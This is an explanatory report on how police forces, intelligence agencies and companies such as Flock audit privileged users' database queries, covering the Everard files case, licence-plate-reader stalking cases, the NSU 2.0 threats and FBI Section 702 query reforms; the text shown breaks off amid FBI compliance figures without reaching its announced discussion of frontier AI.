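# Auditing Privileged Users' Queries to Police Databases, Intelligence Systems and Frontier AI

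## What is a query audit, and who counts as a privileged user?

In a query audit, someone other than the user judges whether the user's requests to an information system were proper. A query is any request that makes a system return or process information, from a name search in a police database to a prompt typed into an AI model. Reviewers work from an audit log, a record of who made each query, when, on what, and ideally why. Police forces and intelligence agencies depend on these reviews because their staff need wide access to do their work. A detective who may open any custody record for a good reason can also open one out of curiosity, for a friend or for a newspaper, and a password can't block only the improper uses. The same problem arises with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, when the people using them run the company or government department that controls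 them.

### One log entry

On 10 March 2021, Detective Constable Tyrone Ward of London's Metropolitan Police opened a record about Wayne Couzens, a police officer whom colleagues had arrested the day before on suspicion of kidnapping Sarah Everard. The High Court judgment *The Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis, R (on the application of)* (Murray, 2026) sets out the details.

| Field | Entry |
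|---|---|
| User | DC Tyrone Ward |
| Time | 10 March 2021, 14:52, for 93 seconds |
| System | NSPIS, which held custody records |
| Search term | None given; officers could open a record from a list of everyone in the cells |
| Result viewed | Detention log of Wayne Couzens |
| Stated reason | None given; investigators asked for one by email five weeks later |

A reviewer can infer from this that someone using Ward's account opened the record, and Ward agreed that he had. The reviewer can also compare the time with the rota. Ward was an acting sergeant in a unit that investigated domestic abuse. Sergeants on its "core" shift scanned the cells for prisoners who belonged to the unit, while those on a "spare" shift caught up on other work and helped when needed. Ward was on a spare shift, which seems to count against him, but he explained that a kidnapping can be a domestic offence, and an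 inspector whom the force called as a witness said she would expect a sergeant to check. She added that a spare-shift sergeant would not routinely look without a request from the core team, and that there was no way to know whether anyone had made one that day.

Even the mechanical fields had to be corrected or reconstructed. The force first alleged a single viewing of "13 minutes odd", but after Ward objected, it replaced this with three viewings of 26, 93 and 191 seconds. Ward opened one case file at 15:41, and investigators had to use metadata to work out which boxes held text at that moment. The domestic abuse box read "no" and the file listed Everard as the victim, but the section for the facts of the offence was blank. Ward said that he had wanted only the facts section and did not recall seeing the rest. The evidence could therefore establish what was in the document when he opened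 it, but not how much of it he read, let alone his motive.

In November 2024 a misconduct panel decided that the force had not proved, on the balance of probabilities, that Ward lacked a policing purpose. The force challenged the decision in the High Court and lost, according to the BBC's *Met loses case over officer accessing Everard files*. Murray found that Ward had no duty to check the records of Couzens and other prisoners, but that this did not mean he was forbidden to.

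### The five steps of an audit

A query audit has to record queries, protect the record, select entries to examine, judge them, and act on the judgment. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work.

Recording fails when a system leaves out a field, when several people share a login, or when someone asks a colleague to run the search. Missing fields are common. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the House of Lords that British police systems typically log some of the when, how and by whom, but very rarely the why (Hansard, *Grand Committee*, 2024). Protection fails when somebody can edit or delete entries afterwards. Engineers have addressed this with tamper-evident logs, which let an outsider detect later changes.

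Which queries get audited depends on what draws attention. The Metropolitan Police looked for improper searches in the Everard case because details of the investigation had leaked to the press. An officer who tracks a former partner through license-plate readers draws no such attention, so the searches may be fully logged but never reviewed. In the Everard case, the first check identified 104 officers and staff who had potentially viewed the files without a legitimate purpose, according to the force's count, quoted in Open Rights Group's *Police to get more data powers despite Sarah Everard records breach*. More than two thirds of those cases required some action.

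Judging a query requires knowledge of the job, and the people who have it are often close to the person under review. Ward's line manager forwarded Ward's explanation to the investigators and noted that he was satisfied with it. The investigators continued anyway, but the panel eventually agreed with the manager. A more distant reviewer might have been harder to persuade, but would also have been less able to tell a routine check of the cells from snooping.

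Someone then has to act on the audit's findings. Ward received formal notice of an investigation 17 months after the searches, and his hearing began more than two years after that. The panel decided the cases of six officers and found gross misconduct by three. Action is even harder when the offender is an institution. A reprimand from the UK's data protection regulator has no legal force, and delli Santi (2024) complains in *DUA Bill*, a briefing for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, that the regulator gave the Home Office three in 2022 and another in 2024.

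### Three kinds of privileged user

A privileged user is someone with more access or a higher rank than an ordinary user. The term covers people in very different positions, and it is useful to distinguish them by which steps of the audit they can defeat.

An *authorised searcher* has permission to query the system and may abuse that permission. Ward was in this position, whatever his motive, because he had a valid login and a job that sometimes required him to open such records. Authorised searchers can invent a pretext or choose a moment when the search will look routine. Ordinary query audits are well suited to checking them because they cannot rewrite the log or choose the reviewer.

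An *administrator* runs the system and, depending on its design, may be able to switch off logging, delete log entries, create a false account, or read stored data without going through the software that writes the log. This makes the recording and protection steps vulnerable to tampering or evasion. The remedies are mostly technical, such as immediately copying each log entry to a place the administrator does not control.

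A *leader*, such as a police chief, agency head, minister or company head, commands the people who select, judge and act. A leader can undermine an audit without touching the log by cutting the reviewers' budget, narrowing their instructions, replacing them, or announcing that the query's purpose was proper. A leader can also have a subordinate run the query, in which case the log records the subordinate's name.

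The Ward case shows how much the usual arrangement depends on rank. Under the police conduct rules, the Commissioner, who heads the force, was responsible for starting the proceedings against Ward and presenting the case. That works when the accused is a detective constable. If a commissioner had opened the file, the internal investigators who emailed Ward would have had to question their own chief. A credible review of a leader needs someone whose post and pay the leader does not control, such as a court, a legislature or an inspector general (an official who investigates a government body and has some legal independence from its head).

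The categories can overlap. The founder of a small company may also hold administrator rights, and a leader without them can order an administrator to use theirs. A second copy of the log, kept in another department, may therefore protect against a rogue technician but not against the head of both departments. Success in catching constables is also weak evidence that audits can catch chiefs, since audits of constables work partly because chiefs want them to.

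### Approval before, audit after, or notice to the person searched for

Auditing is one of several ways to control queries. Another is prior approval, which requires users to get permission before running a query, so a refusal prevents the harm. An audit reviews queries after they have been run. It can deter future misuse and lead to punishment for past misuse, but it cannot reverse a disclosure, such as an officer learning an address or a journalist obtaining a file.

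Prior approval causes delay. Ward's unit asked its sergeants to search the custody database at least once a shift, because arresting officers often failed to report relevant prisoners and the police had a 24-hour limit on detention. Requiring approval for every record would have made these searches too slow to be useful. Organisations therefore tend to keep prior approval for searches that are rare or especially intrusive, as the FBI came to do with searches for Americans in communications intercepted under Section 702, a US surveillance law. An approver also depends on what the applicant chooses to disclose, and approval by a subordinate doesn't protect against misuse by a leader.

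Notice means telling people that someone has searched for them. They may spot misuse that a reviewer would miss, because they know things the reviewer doesn't. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of an officer suspected of using the Police National Computer to check on a neighbour, family member or friend. A neighbour would recognise the officer's name, if the notice included it, while a reviewer may not know that the two are connected. Notice also reaches someone outside the organisation who can complain to a court or a newspaper, so it offers some protection against misuse by the organisation's leaders. But it would warn a suspect in a live investigation, so police and intelligence agencies would have to delay or omit it in many of the cases where the search was most intrusive.

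### What the law requires of a police log

Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires police logs to cover at least six operations: collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure. For consultation, which includes looking someone up, and for disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, date and time. It must also identify the person responsible as far as possible, and the recipients of any data disclosed. The logs may be used only for checking that processing was lawful, for self-monitoring, for keeping the data intact and secure, and for criminal proceedings.

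Section 62 of the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* carried the same duty into British law, including the requirement to record a justification. Parliament removed that requirement through section 82 of the Data (Use and Access) Act, in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*, which deletes the words "justification for, and" from the rules on consultation and disclosure. The change took effect on 20 August 2025, according to a table in the law firm Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. In *What is logging?*, the ICO, the UK regulator, summarises what forces must still record as the "who, what and when". Forces may still ask for reasons.

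American rules take the form of security standards. The auditing section of SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of controls, covers the content, review and protection of logs. Its basic list for each entry covers the type of event, time, place, source, outcome and identities involved, but not the reason for the query. The FBI's CJIS Security Policy, which binds agencies that use the bureau's criminal justice data, applies similar controls and calls for a weekly review of audit records.

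### Should the log contain a reason?

The British government's main argument for dropping the justification was that someone accessing records inappropriately is unlikely to record an honest one. The explanatory notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) make this argument and add that justifications are difficult for police systems to capture. The government's *Data (Use and Access) Bill factsheet* (2024) said that typed reasons were rarely relied upon and predicted that the change would save up to 1.5 million police hours a year, worth about £42.8 million. In the Lords debate, the minister, Baroness Jones, said that the National Police Chiefs' Council did not expect the change to impede any investigation into unlawful access. She argued that times, dates and identities were far more effective for monitoring misuse.

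According to Hansard, Clement-Jones replied that having to give a reason makes a person think before searching, and that the reason is evidence of whether the person acted with malicious intent. Both points are stronger than the government allowed. Its argument concerns determined liars, but many improper searches may come from people who are merely curious, and having to give a reason might stop some of them. Nobody in the debate cited a measurement of whether it does. Even a false reason helps an investigator, because it commits the user to an account at the moment of the search that others can check against case files and rotas. Ward gave his explanation five weeks late and "from memory", and he got his own shift wrong. A reason typed at 14:52 would have prevented an honest mistake about his shift and left him no time to prepare a lie. It would not have decided the case, because he would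 presumably have typed what he later said, that he was looking for prisoners who belonged to his unit.

The savings are harder to believe. Clement-Jones thought £42.8 million suspiciously exact, but it comes to about £28.50 for each of the 1.5 million hours, so the precision may only reflect an hourly rate. The larger problem is that if the systems very rarely captured reasons, as he says, officers cannot have been spending 1.5 million hours a year typing them. Much of the saving would then come from avoiding the cost of starting to comply with the law. The previous government had already moved the compliance deadline for older systems from May 2023 to May 2026.

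He also warned that departing from Article 25 would affect the EU's recognition of British data protection as adequate, on which the free flow of personal data depends. But the European Commission assessed the law as amended by the 2025 Act and in December 2025 renewed its adequacy decisions for six years, according to EU Reporter's *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025).

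Both sides argued about the officer who searches on his own initiative. When a superior orders the search, the officer has no motive to lie in the reason field and some motive to protect himself, so he may well write down who gave the order. A log that holds only names, times and records would not show that the superior was involved.

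## How have police insiders misused databases, and how were they found out?

Police officers who misuse a database mostly look up people they know. The Associated Press (AP), in *Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases* (2016), found officers who had searched for romantic partners, neighbours and business associates. It found fewer political searches. Two Miami-Dade officers ran checks on a journalist who had aired unflattering stories about their department. A former county commissioner in Minnesota alleged that officials had looked her up for ten years because she questioned county spending and the sheriff's programmes. An appeals court rejected her lawsuit because she had not shown that the searches were improper. The Metropolitan Police had the same trouble with Ward, because a log can prove that a search happened without proving why.

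### Attempts to count the misuse

The AP asked all 50 states and about three dozen of the largest police departments for their records, and counted more than 325 firings, suspensions and resignations over database misuse between 2013 and 2015, plus more than 250 reprimands or milder penalties. These figures are rough. Some departments produced no records, and Florida reported about 400 violations of its driver database in two years without saying how it had punished anyone. The tally also includes some officers who had only looked up their own names. The AP called its total an undercount, which must be right, because the reporters could find only cases that an employer had already caught.

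In 2013, Minnesota's Legislative Auditor instead examined the logs of the state's driver's license database, which more than 11,000 police employees had used in a year. Staff looked for signs of personal use, such as officers looking up themselves or their relatives, or searching disproportionately for men or for women. They flagged more than half of the users, according to MPR News' *Auditor* (2013). But they did not investigate the flagged searches, and their evaluation manager told legislators that they had only wanted to see whether the problem went beyond a few people.

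The same audit reported 88 confirmed misusers, all from investigations in fiscal year 2012. They made up 0.8% of users, whereas more than 50% were flagged, and the true rate could lie almost anywhere between. An officer could fail the sex-ratio test innocently by patrolling an area where most drivers are men. The 88, in turn, included only people whom someone had a reason to investigate. The state suspended 28 of them and sent letters to 44, and their own agencies fired two, CBS News reported. By April 2014 the state had begun random audits and required officers to give a purpose when they looked up license photos, according to an update in the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases*. It had also installed software to look for odd patterns, though the auditor wanted better rules for it.

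The Washington Post's August 2026 count covers only automated license-plate readers. These roadside cameras record the plate, place and time of each passing car, so police can see where a car has been. Reporters found in police and court records at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged or accused of using the readers for unauthorised purposes, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer version, *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*. In 26 of the cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, the exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. The share may be higher, because in other cases the authorities did not say who the target was. Local media had already covered many of the cases, so this count too includes only officers who were caught and whose cases were made public. By late September the Post's figure had risen to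 at least 100 police employees, as quoted in Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026).

The Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, keeps the longest list, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), which held 197 entries in early September 2026. Not every entry concerns a dishonest officer. Some concern innocent drivers whom police stopped because of a camera error, and one concerns a camera in Utah that nobody could explain. The firm also has a stake in the argument, because it represents residents who are suing Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, to stop the cities from searching plate data without a warrant. A federal judge ruled for Norfolk, and the residents said they would appeal, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. Readers can check the firm's work,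 however, because each entry links to an original report.

### What Flock records, and what an officer has to type

Flock Safety, a company based in Atlanta, supplied the system in 46 of the Post's first 50 cases. It has more than 120,000 cameras across the United States, and police agencies can share their data with one another across city and state lines. Without a warrant, an officer with a login can type in a plate number to see where cameras have recorded the car, or put the plate on a "hot list" to get an alert the next time a camera records it. Flock logs each search with the user, the time, the plate and the stated reason.

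The reasons officers enter for their searches have often been worthless. Flock's training guides tell officers to give details, but the software long accepted anything they typed. The Institute for Justice obtained Norfolk's records through its lawsuit and found that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" and nobody noticed. In Joplin, Missouri, an advocacy group found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and that officers had linked less than 3% to a criminal case.

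Prosecutors allege that a Milwaukee officer searched 179 times in two months for the cars of a woman he was dating and her former partner, and that he entered the same vague reason, "investigation", every time. The reason field did not distinguish him from his colleagues, who also used that word. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Wisconsin counted it more than 1,000 times in the department's searches for 2025. But few real investigations require 179 searches for two cars, so a supervisor who sorted the log by plate would have had good reason to question him.

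Flock has offered better safeguards, but until recently it let police agencies decide whether to use them. From July 2025 an agency could require a case number for every search. A case number is a stronger check than a typed reason because a reviewer can open the case file and see whether the plate belongs there. In April 2026 Flock added Audit Assistance, which alerts an agency's administrators to unusual search patterns. These include repeated searches for one plate, bursts of searches in the middle of the night and, according to Techlicious, searches for the same plate under several case numbers, which might mean an officer is inventing cases. About a quarter of agencies had switched on Audit Assistance when the Post investigated.

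A week after the Post's report, Flock announced that it would make both features compulsory for police by the end of 2026. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), wrote that the company would also automatically suspend a user's access when activity looked abnormal, until an administrator had reviewed it. Officers can skip the case number in an emergency, but the software will flag each such search for review. Flock also cut its default storage period for plate data from 30 days to seven, which limits how far back a stalker can look. Existing customers keep their current periods.

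### How the cases came to light

The best-documented cases were discovered through internal audits, victims' complaints, journalists' inquiries or public search logs. The examples below come mainly from the case list in the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, and several are still allegations.

| How it surfaced | Place | Alleged or admitted misuse |
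|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 searches for an ex-girlfriend in 10 days |
| Internal audit | Niceville, Florida | 192 improper searches, some for a fellow officer |
| Victim's complaint | Menasha, Wisconsin | Searches for a girlfriend, labelled "welfare" checks |
| Victim's complaint | Winnebago County, Illinois | Tracking an ex-girlfriend and her new partner |
| Journalist's inquiry | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands of searches for an ex-fiancée over several years |
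| Journalist reading public logs | Georgetown, Indiana | Searches for a wife and a male acquaintance |
| Victim reading public logs | Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 179 searches for a girlfriend and her ex |

The Institute for Justice reviewed dozens of stalking cases and found that only a few had begun with an internal investigation. Most came to light after victims went to the police, usually to report stalking more generally. That is damning for police supervision, but it is partly because stalkers give themselves away to their victims. A police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, texted his ex-wife to demand to know where she had taken their children, and later described a restaurant she had visited and the day-care centre she had hidden from him. A neighbour whom an officer looks up out of curiosity gets no such texts and so has nothing to report.

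Audits therefore tend to find misuse that might never have prompted a complaint. In Fayetteville, Georgia, for example, the police department fired three officers over alleged searches for themselves, or for friends or relatives who might even have asked for the search.

The Milwaukee case depended on a website, Have I Been Flocked, which collects search logs that local governments have released under public records laws. Anyone can enter a plate and see which officers searched for it. The victim entered hers and recognised misuse that no supervisor had noticed. The site lets people find out that police have searched for them without the agency having to consent each time, but it covers only places that have released their logs. Reporters have used the same kind of data. In Florida, TCPalm journalists noticed strange patterns in a sheriff's office's records, and police later arrested a deputy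 who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

### Did new audits cause the surge of 2026?

Reports of misuse multiplied from July 2026, especially in Georgia, and several of the largest groups of cases followed new audits. Albany's police department fired five officers after Audit Assistance software flagged signs of misconduct, and the Georgia Bureau of Investigation announced charges against them on 6 July in *GBI Arrests Five Former Albany Police Department Officers for Misuse* (2026). Savannah fired six employees after the same software identified possible misuse, according to Croft's *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (2026). The sheriff of Bibb County credited the tool with exposing deputies who had tracked people they knew. Gwinnett County's police gained access to a new auditing system in June and found further cases,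 according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse*.

Some of the misuse happened long before the arrests. In August 2026, investigators charged a former officer from Polk County over searches she had allegedly made in 2024 and 2025. The surge in arrests is therefore weak evidence that officers were behaving worse in 2026, and better evidence that their employers had started checking for misuse.

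Audits do not explain all of these cases. Gwinnett County's first arrest came in May, before the new system. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, an investigation began after an officer's ex-girlfriend asked a court for protection. Publicity also gave police chiefs a reason to check their logs, with or without new software. In Indianapolis, prosecutors charged five officers in September after the Post reported on misuse there. Whether misuse leads to an arrest also depends on state law. Georgia is one of at least eight states that make misuse of plate readers a crime, and the same search elsewhere may lead only to a resignation. Idaho's attorney general said he could not prosecute a sheriff for such searches because the state had no specific offence.

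Some agencies concluded that reviewing searches afterwards was not enough. Gwinnett's officers now need prior approval, which will presumably be slower. They must send each request, with a justification, to a supervisor, who decides whether the search is needed and, if so, runs it. Milwaukee withdrew most officers' access to the database, and Lufkin, Texas, switched off its cameras.

### Do the logs catch the culprits?

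Flock argues that officers rarely misuse its network and that its logs expose those who do. The Post's original 50 officers amount to roughly one in 2,800 of the company's about 140,000 active users. Langley told the Post that "Flock actually found cops that abused their power," as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, said more than 40 officers would have escaped discipline without the company.

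The first half of this argument assumes that every officer who misused the system was caught. Minnesota's 88 confirmed misusers in a single year were about one in 125 users, more than twenty times Flock's rate. The comparison is loose because Minnesota's figure probably includes milder misconduct than the Post's, but it suggests that a low count may reflect a lack of scrutiny more than good behavior by officers.

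Logs have helped prove misuse much more than they have helped detect it. Once somebody suspects an officer, a log can settle what would otherwise be one person's word against another's. Minnesota's auditor, James Nobles, told legislators that the audit trail had supplied the information needed to fire and charge a state employee who had looked up thousands of drivers, according to the Minnesota Legislative Audit Commission's *Minutes* (2013). But in several recent cases, the logs held glaring evidence long before anyone acted on it. An officer in Lufkin allegedly ran over 10,000 searches on a former girlfriend and her acquaintances, according to the Institute for Justice. A deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, faces more than 400 felony charges over 6,000 searches, and the deputy in Louisiana carried on for years until a reporter asked about him. A weekly list of the most-searched plates would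 probably have exposed all three.

Audit Assistance is meant to fill that gap, and the arrests in Georgia show that it finds some offenders. The number it misses is unknown. Flock will not disclose the tool's criteria because, it says, they would help officers avoid detection, and the ACLU objects that nobody has independently evaluated the tool. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the new features but said they should not replace human audits until there is evidence that they work. An outside researcher could test the tool fairly without Flock publishing its thresholds, by planting fake improper searches among real ones and counting how many the software flagged.

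The alerts also go to the agency that employs the officer, and an agency can ignore them. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective with misconduct after he allegedly misused Flock while investigating a colleague's misuse of it. In some small towns, the police chief is the administrator who receives the alerts, and several chiefs have been accused of misuse.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) that police should need a warrant to search a particular vehicle's past movements. Christian Quinn, a former police commander who advises agencies, told the Post that this could delay the response to an active threat. His objection is strongest for a live search after a kidnapping and much weaker when an officer wants a month of a car's past movements, so the law could treat the two differently.

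### The dispute over names in shared logs

An agency that shares its cameras can consult a "network audit", a log of outside agencies' searches of its data. This lets one police force notice misuse by another, and public records requests have put many of these logs online. On 11 December 2025 Flock removed officers' names, license plates and vehicle descriptions from the logs, according to a police reply quoted in Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* reported an email in which Flock also listed the typed reason for each search among the deletions and said the deletions would protect active investigations and officers' safety.

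The website, which opposes Flock, objects that the change prevents anyone outside the officer's own agency from detecting misuse. In *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, Van Pelt describes a deputy in Echols County, Georgia, whom state investigators charged with misusing the system. The public logs showed that she had searched for one plate 205 times over 124 days, most often giving the reason as "Case". Without names and plates, those searches would appear in the logs as unconnected entries among many others. Van Pelt admits that such a pattern is easier to see once you know whom to suspect. In the records of another Georgia town, whose police chief was under arrest, a different officer's searches looked more suspicious than the chief's.

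Flock's concern has some merit, because a suspect who found his own plate in a published log would learn that detectives were interested in him. But Flock could have addressed it with less damage by giving each officer and each plate the same code in every search, which would hide identities but still show repeated searches. Have I Been Flocked already uses codes for plates on its pages about individual officers. With codes, however, a victim who wanted to check her own plate could no longer recognise it. Publishing the log after a delay might serve her better, since most investigations eventually end.

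### Shared logins and the "NSU 2.0" threats

All these methods assume that the person named in the log made the search, which isn't always true. Prosecutors in Indianapolis allege that an officer used a colleague's Flock login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten searches for a co-worker who had no access. A former sheriff's employee in Effingham County, Georgia, allegedly kept using the department's system after leaving, more than 60 times in three weeks. Have I Been Flocked marks accounts as possibly shared if they are active around the clock, but one obsessed user can produce the same pattern.

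The best-known failure to trace a query to a person happened in Germany. In August 2018 Seda Başay-Yıldız, a lawyer in Frankfurt, received a fax that threatened to kill her young daughter and gave the family's private address. She had represented relatives of a man murdered by the National Socialist Underground (NSU), a neo-Nazi terrorist group, and the fax was signed "NSU 2.0". Investigators discovered that someone had looked up her details on a computer at a Frankfurt police station shortly before the fax arrived. The query was logged under a policewoman's login, but her colleagues had been able to use the computer under it, so investigators could not tell from the log who had made the query.

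Over the next few years, politicians, artists and other public figures received more threats with the same signature. Someone had also used police computers in the state of Hesse, which includes Frankfurt, to look up the comedian İdil Baydar and the left-wing politician Janine Wissler. In 2022 a Frankfurt court convicted a man from Berlin, who was not a police officer, of sending the threats. Prosecutors believed that he had obtained personal details by phoning police stations and posing as an official. Başay-Yıldız doubted that this explained the police computer search on her own family.

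Hesse responded by introducing random checks, in which officers have to justify a sample of their searches. These checks can catch misuse that is too rare to look unusual and that the victim never discovers. But reviewers question the owner of the login. If several people use the same login, the owner can honestly say that someone else ran the search, leaving the reviewer, like the Frankfurt investigators, not knowing who did.

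## What did auditing change in searches of intelligence databases?

In September 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, answered a senator's question about deliberate misuse of its systems. The letter (NSA Office of the Inspector General, 2013) lists 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003. They resemble the police cases. In at least seven, an employee had searched for or listened to a spouse, a partner or a former partner. One woman found a foreign number in her husband's phone, set the NSA's system to collect that number's calls, and ended up recording her husband. In the mildest case, a serviceman searched a country's phone numbers to help him learn the language.

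| How the case surfaced | Cases | Time from misuse to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Review of query logs | 4 | Four days in one case, the same year in the other three |
| NSA compliance office | 1 | The year after the misuse began |
| Polygraph test or the employee's own admission | 5 | From under a year to about seven years; not given for one |
| Tip | 1 | About five years after the misuse began |
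| Not stated | 1 | Not stated |

The log reviewers worked quickly. On his first day with access, a serviceman searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and reviewers at his site found the searches four days later. The case that took longest to discover involved a civilian abroad who looked up his girlfriend's phone number in 2004 and admitted it in 2011, before a routine polygraph test. The system showed him her call records because she was foreign, but it blocked his search for his own home number because that number belonged to an American.

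But the reviewers found only four of the twelve cases, all involving searches of communications that the NSA already held. In four other cases employees had "tasked" a phone number, telling the system to start collecting its calls, and these came to light only through admissions or a tip. One man tasked nine women's numbers over about five years, until a woman he was sleeping with suspected that he was listening to her calls and told another government employee. Twelve cases are too few to show that reviewers neglected tasking. Still, three of the five admissions came during or shortly before a polygraph test, and an organisation with only logs would probably have missed those three cases.

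Few of the 12 were punished heavily. Seven resigned or retired before their agencies had decided on or carried out a punishment. Two servicemen were demoted and lost half their pay for two months, and a third lost his access to classified information. Two civilians were reprimanded, one of whom was also suspended without pay for ten days. The letter mentions no prosecution. In two cases, the NSA could not tell from its records whether it had referred the matter to the Justice Department.

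### The rules for searching Section 702 data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress enacted in 2008, let US agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. The FISA Court, which sits mostly in secret, approved the categories of intelligence and the agencies' rules once a year rather than issuing an order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, quotes an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies could not target an American, but when an American wrote to a target, they collected that message too.

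A U.S. person query is a search of this collection using a name, phone number, email address or other term that identifies an American or a protected U.S. resident. The "person" can be a company. The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to its open national security investigations, about 3% of targets in 2025, so it can search only that part of the collection.

Under the FBI's rules a search has to pass a query standard with three parts:

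- **Purpose:** the user must be trying to retrieve foreign intelligence.
- **Justification:** the user must have specific facts suggesting that the search is reasonably likely to find some.
- **Design:** the user must choose terms that avoid retrieving unnecessary information.

An agent who searches for an American's phone number because a known foreign spy has been calling it would normally meet the standard, but searching for everyone arrested at a demonstration, in case one of them has foreign contacts, fails the justification requirement. The standard is much easier to meet than the one for wiretapping someone in the United States under the older parts of FISA, which require the government to show a court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

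### How the FBI came to search for protesters and donors

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division regularly check the FBI's searches. For several years they found little wrong, but from about 2016 they saw improper searches increase, and they blamed many of these on "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard for searches. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered from the department's own Office of the Inspector General, describes this history.

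Two features of the FBI's software multiplied the mistakes. A batch tool let a user search for a long list of terms on a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. The software also included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out. The FBI chose this default so that agents would not miss a threat, but some agents unknowingly searched Americans' intercepted messages.

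The FBI also did not make its staff write down a reason for their searches, although the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Counterterrorism Center did. In 2018 the FISA Court ruled that the FBI's practice violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The FBI responded in 2019 by asking for a reason, though users could pick one from a menu.

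The lawyers kept finding serious violations in 2020 and 2021. FBI staff had run a batch search on people arrested in connection with the protests of summer 2020, and another on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They had also searched for members of Congress and for people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The rules then allowed searches for foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, but in each case staff lacked specific facts to suggest that they would find either. The court called the problems "substantial and persistent" in September 2021.

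These findings don't prove that anyone at the FBI was spying on political opponents. The searches covered people of opposing politics, and the lawyers mostly found misunderstanding. But when an analyst searches intercepted communications for a donor's name, the donor loses the same privacy whatever the analyst's motive. An audit that looked only for malice would have missed most of these searches.

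### What each reform achieved

The FBI first changed its software, on orders from the Justice Department, in June and August 2021, so that searches no longer included Section 702 data unless users chose to include it. The FBI ran 3,171,012 U.S. person queries between January and June 2021 and 223,041 in the next six months, a drop of 93%, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The board is an independent federal agency, but it never voted on this staff report because it lacked a quorum.

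The 93% overstates what the new default did. According to a footnote in the same report, almost all of the first half's total came from one user's large batch searches for potential American victims of a Russian cyber operation. The FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches that same summer. The firmer evidence for the opt-in is that it eliminated most of the accidental improper searches, which had been a large group, without anyone having to judge individual searches.

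The second reform replaced the menu of reasons with a text box. From autumn 2021 users had to type the specific facts behind a U.S. person query before they could see the results. Some found ways to read the results without typing anything, so in September 2023 the FBI made users fill in the box before the search would run.

Over this period the share of reviewed searches that failed the query standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year from April 2024. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that written reasons had probably helped, by making people think about the standard and giving auditors something to check. It did not try to separate their effect from that of the other reforms. The FBI's figures are about the closest thing to the measurement the British debate lacked, and they support keeping a reason field. But the FBI's users knew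 a lawyer might read what they typed, whereas nobody was reading the entries of the Norfolk officer who typed "la la la la".

The percentages are also less exact than they look. The earlier ones came from samples of searches at selected field offices, and the pandemic limited the lawyers' visits. One person's mistakes could also skew a percentage. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report that 5.29% of the FBI's reviewed searches broke some rule between December 2023 and May 2024, when most of the reforms were already in force. Without one analyst who had misunderstood the procedures, the figure would have been 1.61%.

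The FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches in June 2021 and extended the rule to every batch in September 2023. The Justice Department's lawyers had found tens of thousands of improper searches in batches from 2019 to 2021. Between the September 2023 change and the inspector general's report, they found two. Some of that improvement came from FBI staff running far fewer batches. They ran about 50 a quarter in 2022, but only about 30 in total between September 2023 and May 2025. The rule had a better test in 2025, when the number of searches inside batches rose about fivefold to 3,486 and the lawyers still reported only a few failures.

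In April 2024 Congress went further in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. It required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every U.S. person query in advance, except in emergencies, and the FBI decided that only lawyers could do it. The department's lawyers then examined all 9,089 searches that the FBI labelled as U.S. person queries in the first year. They found that 127 broke a rule, of which 68 failed the query standard itself:

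| Why the search failed the standard | Searches |
|---|---|
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
| User left out a limit on the search, or searched too broadly | 13 |
| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 |

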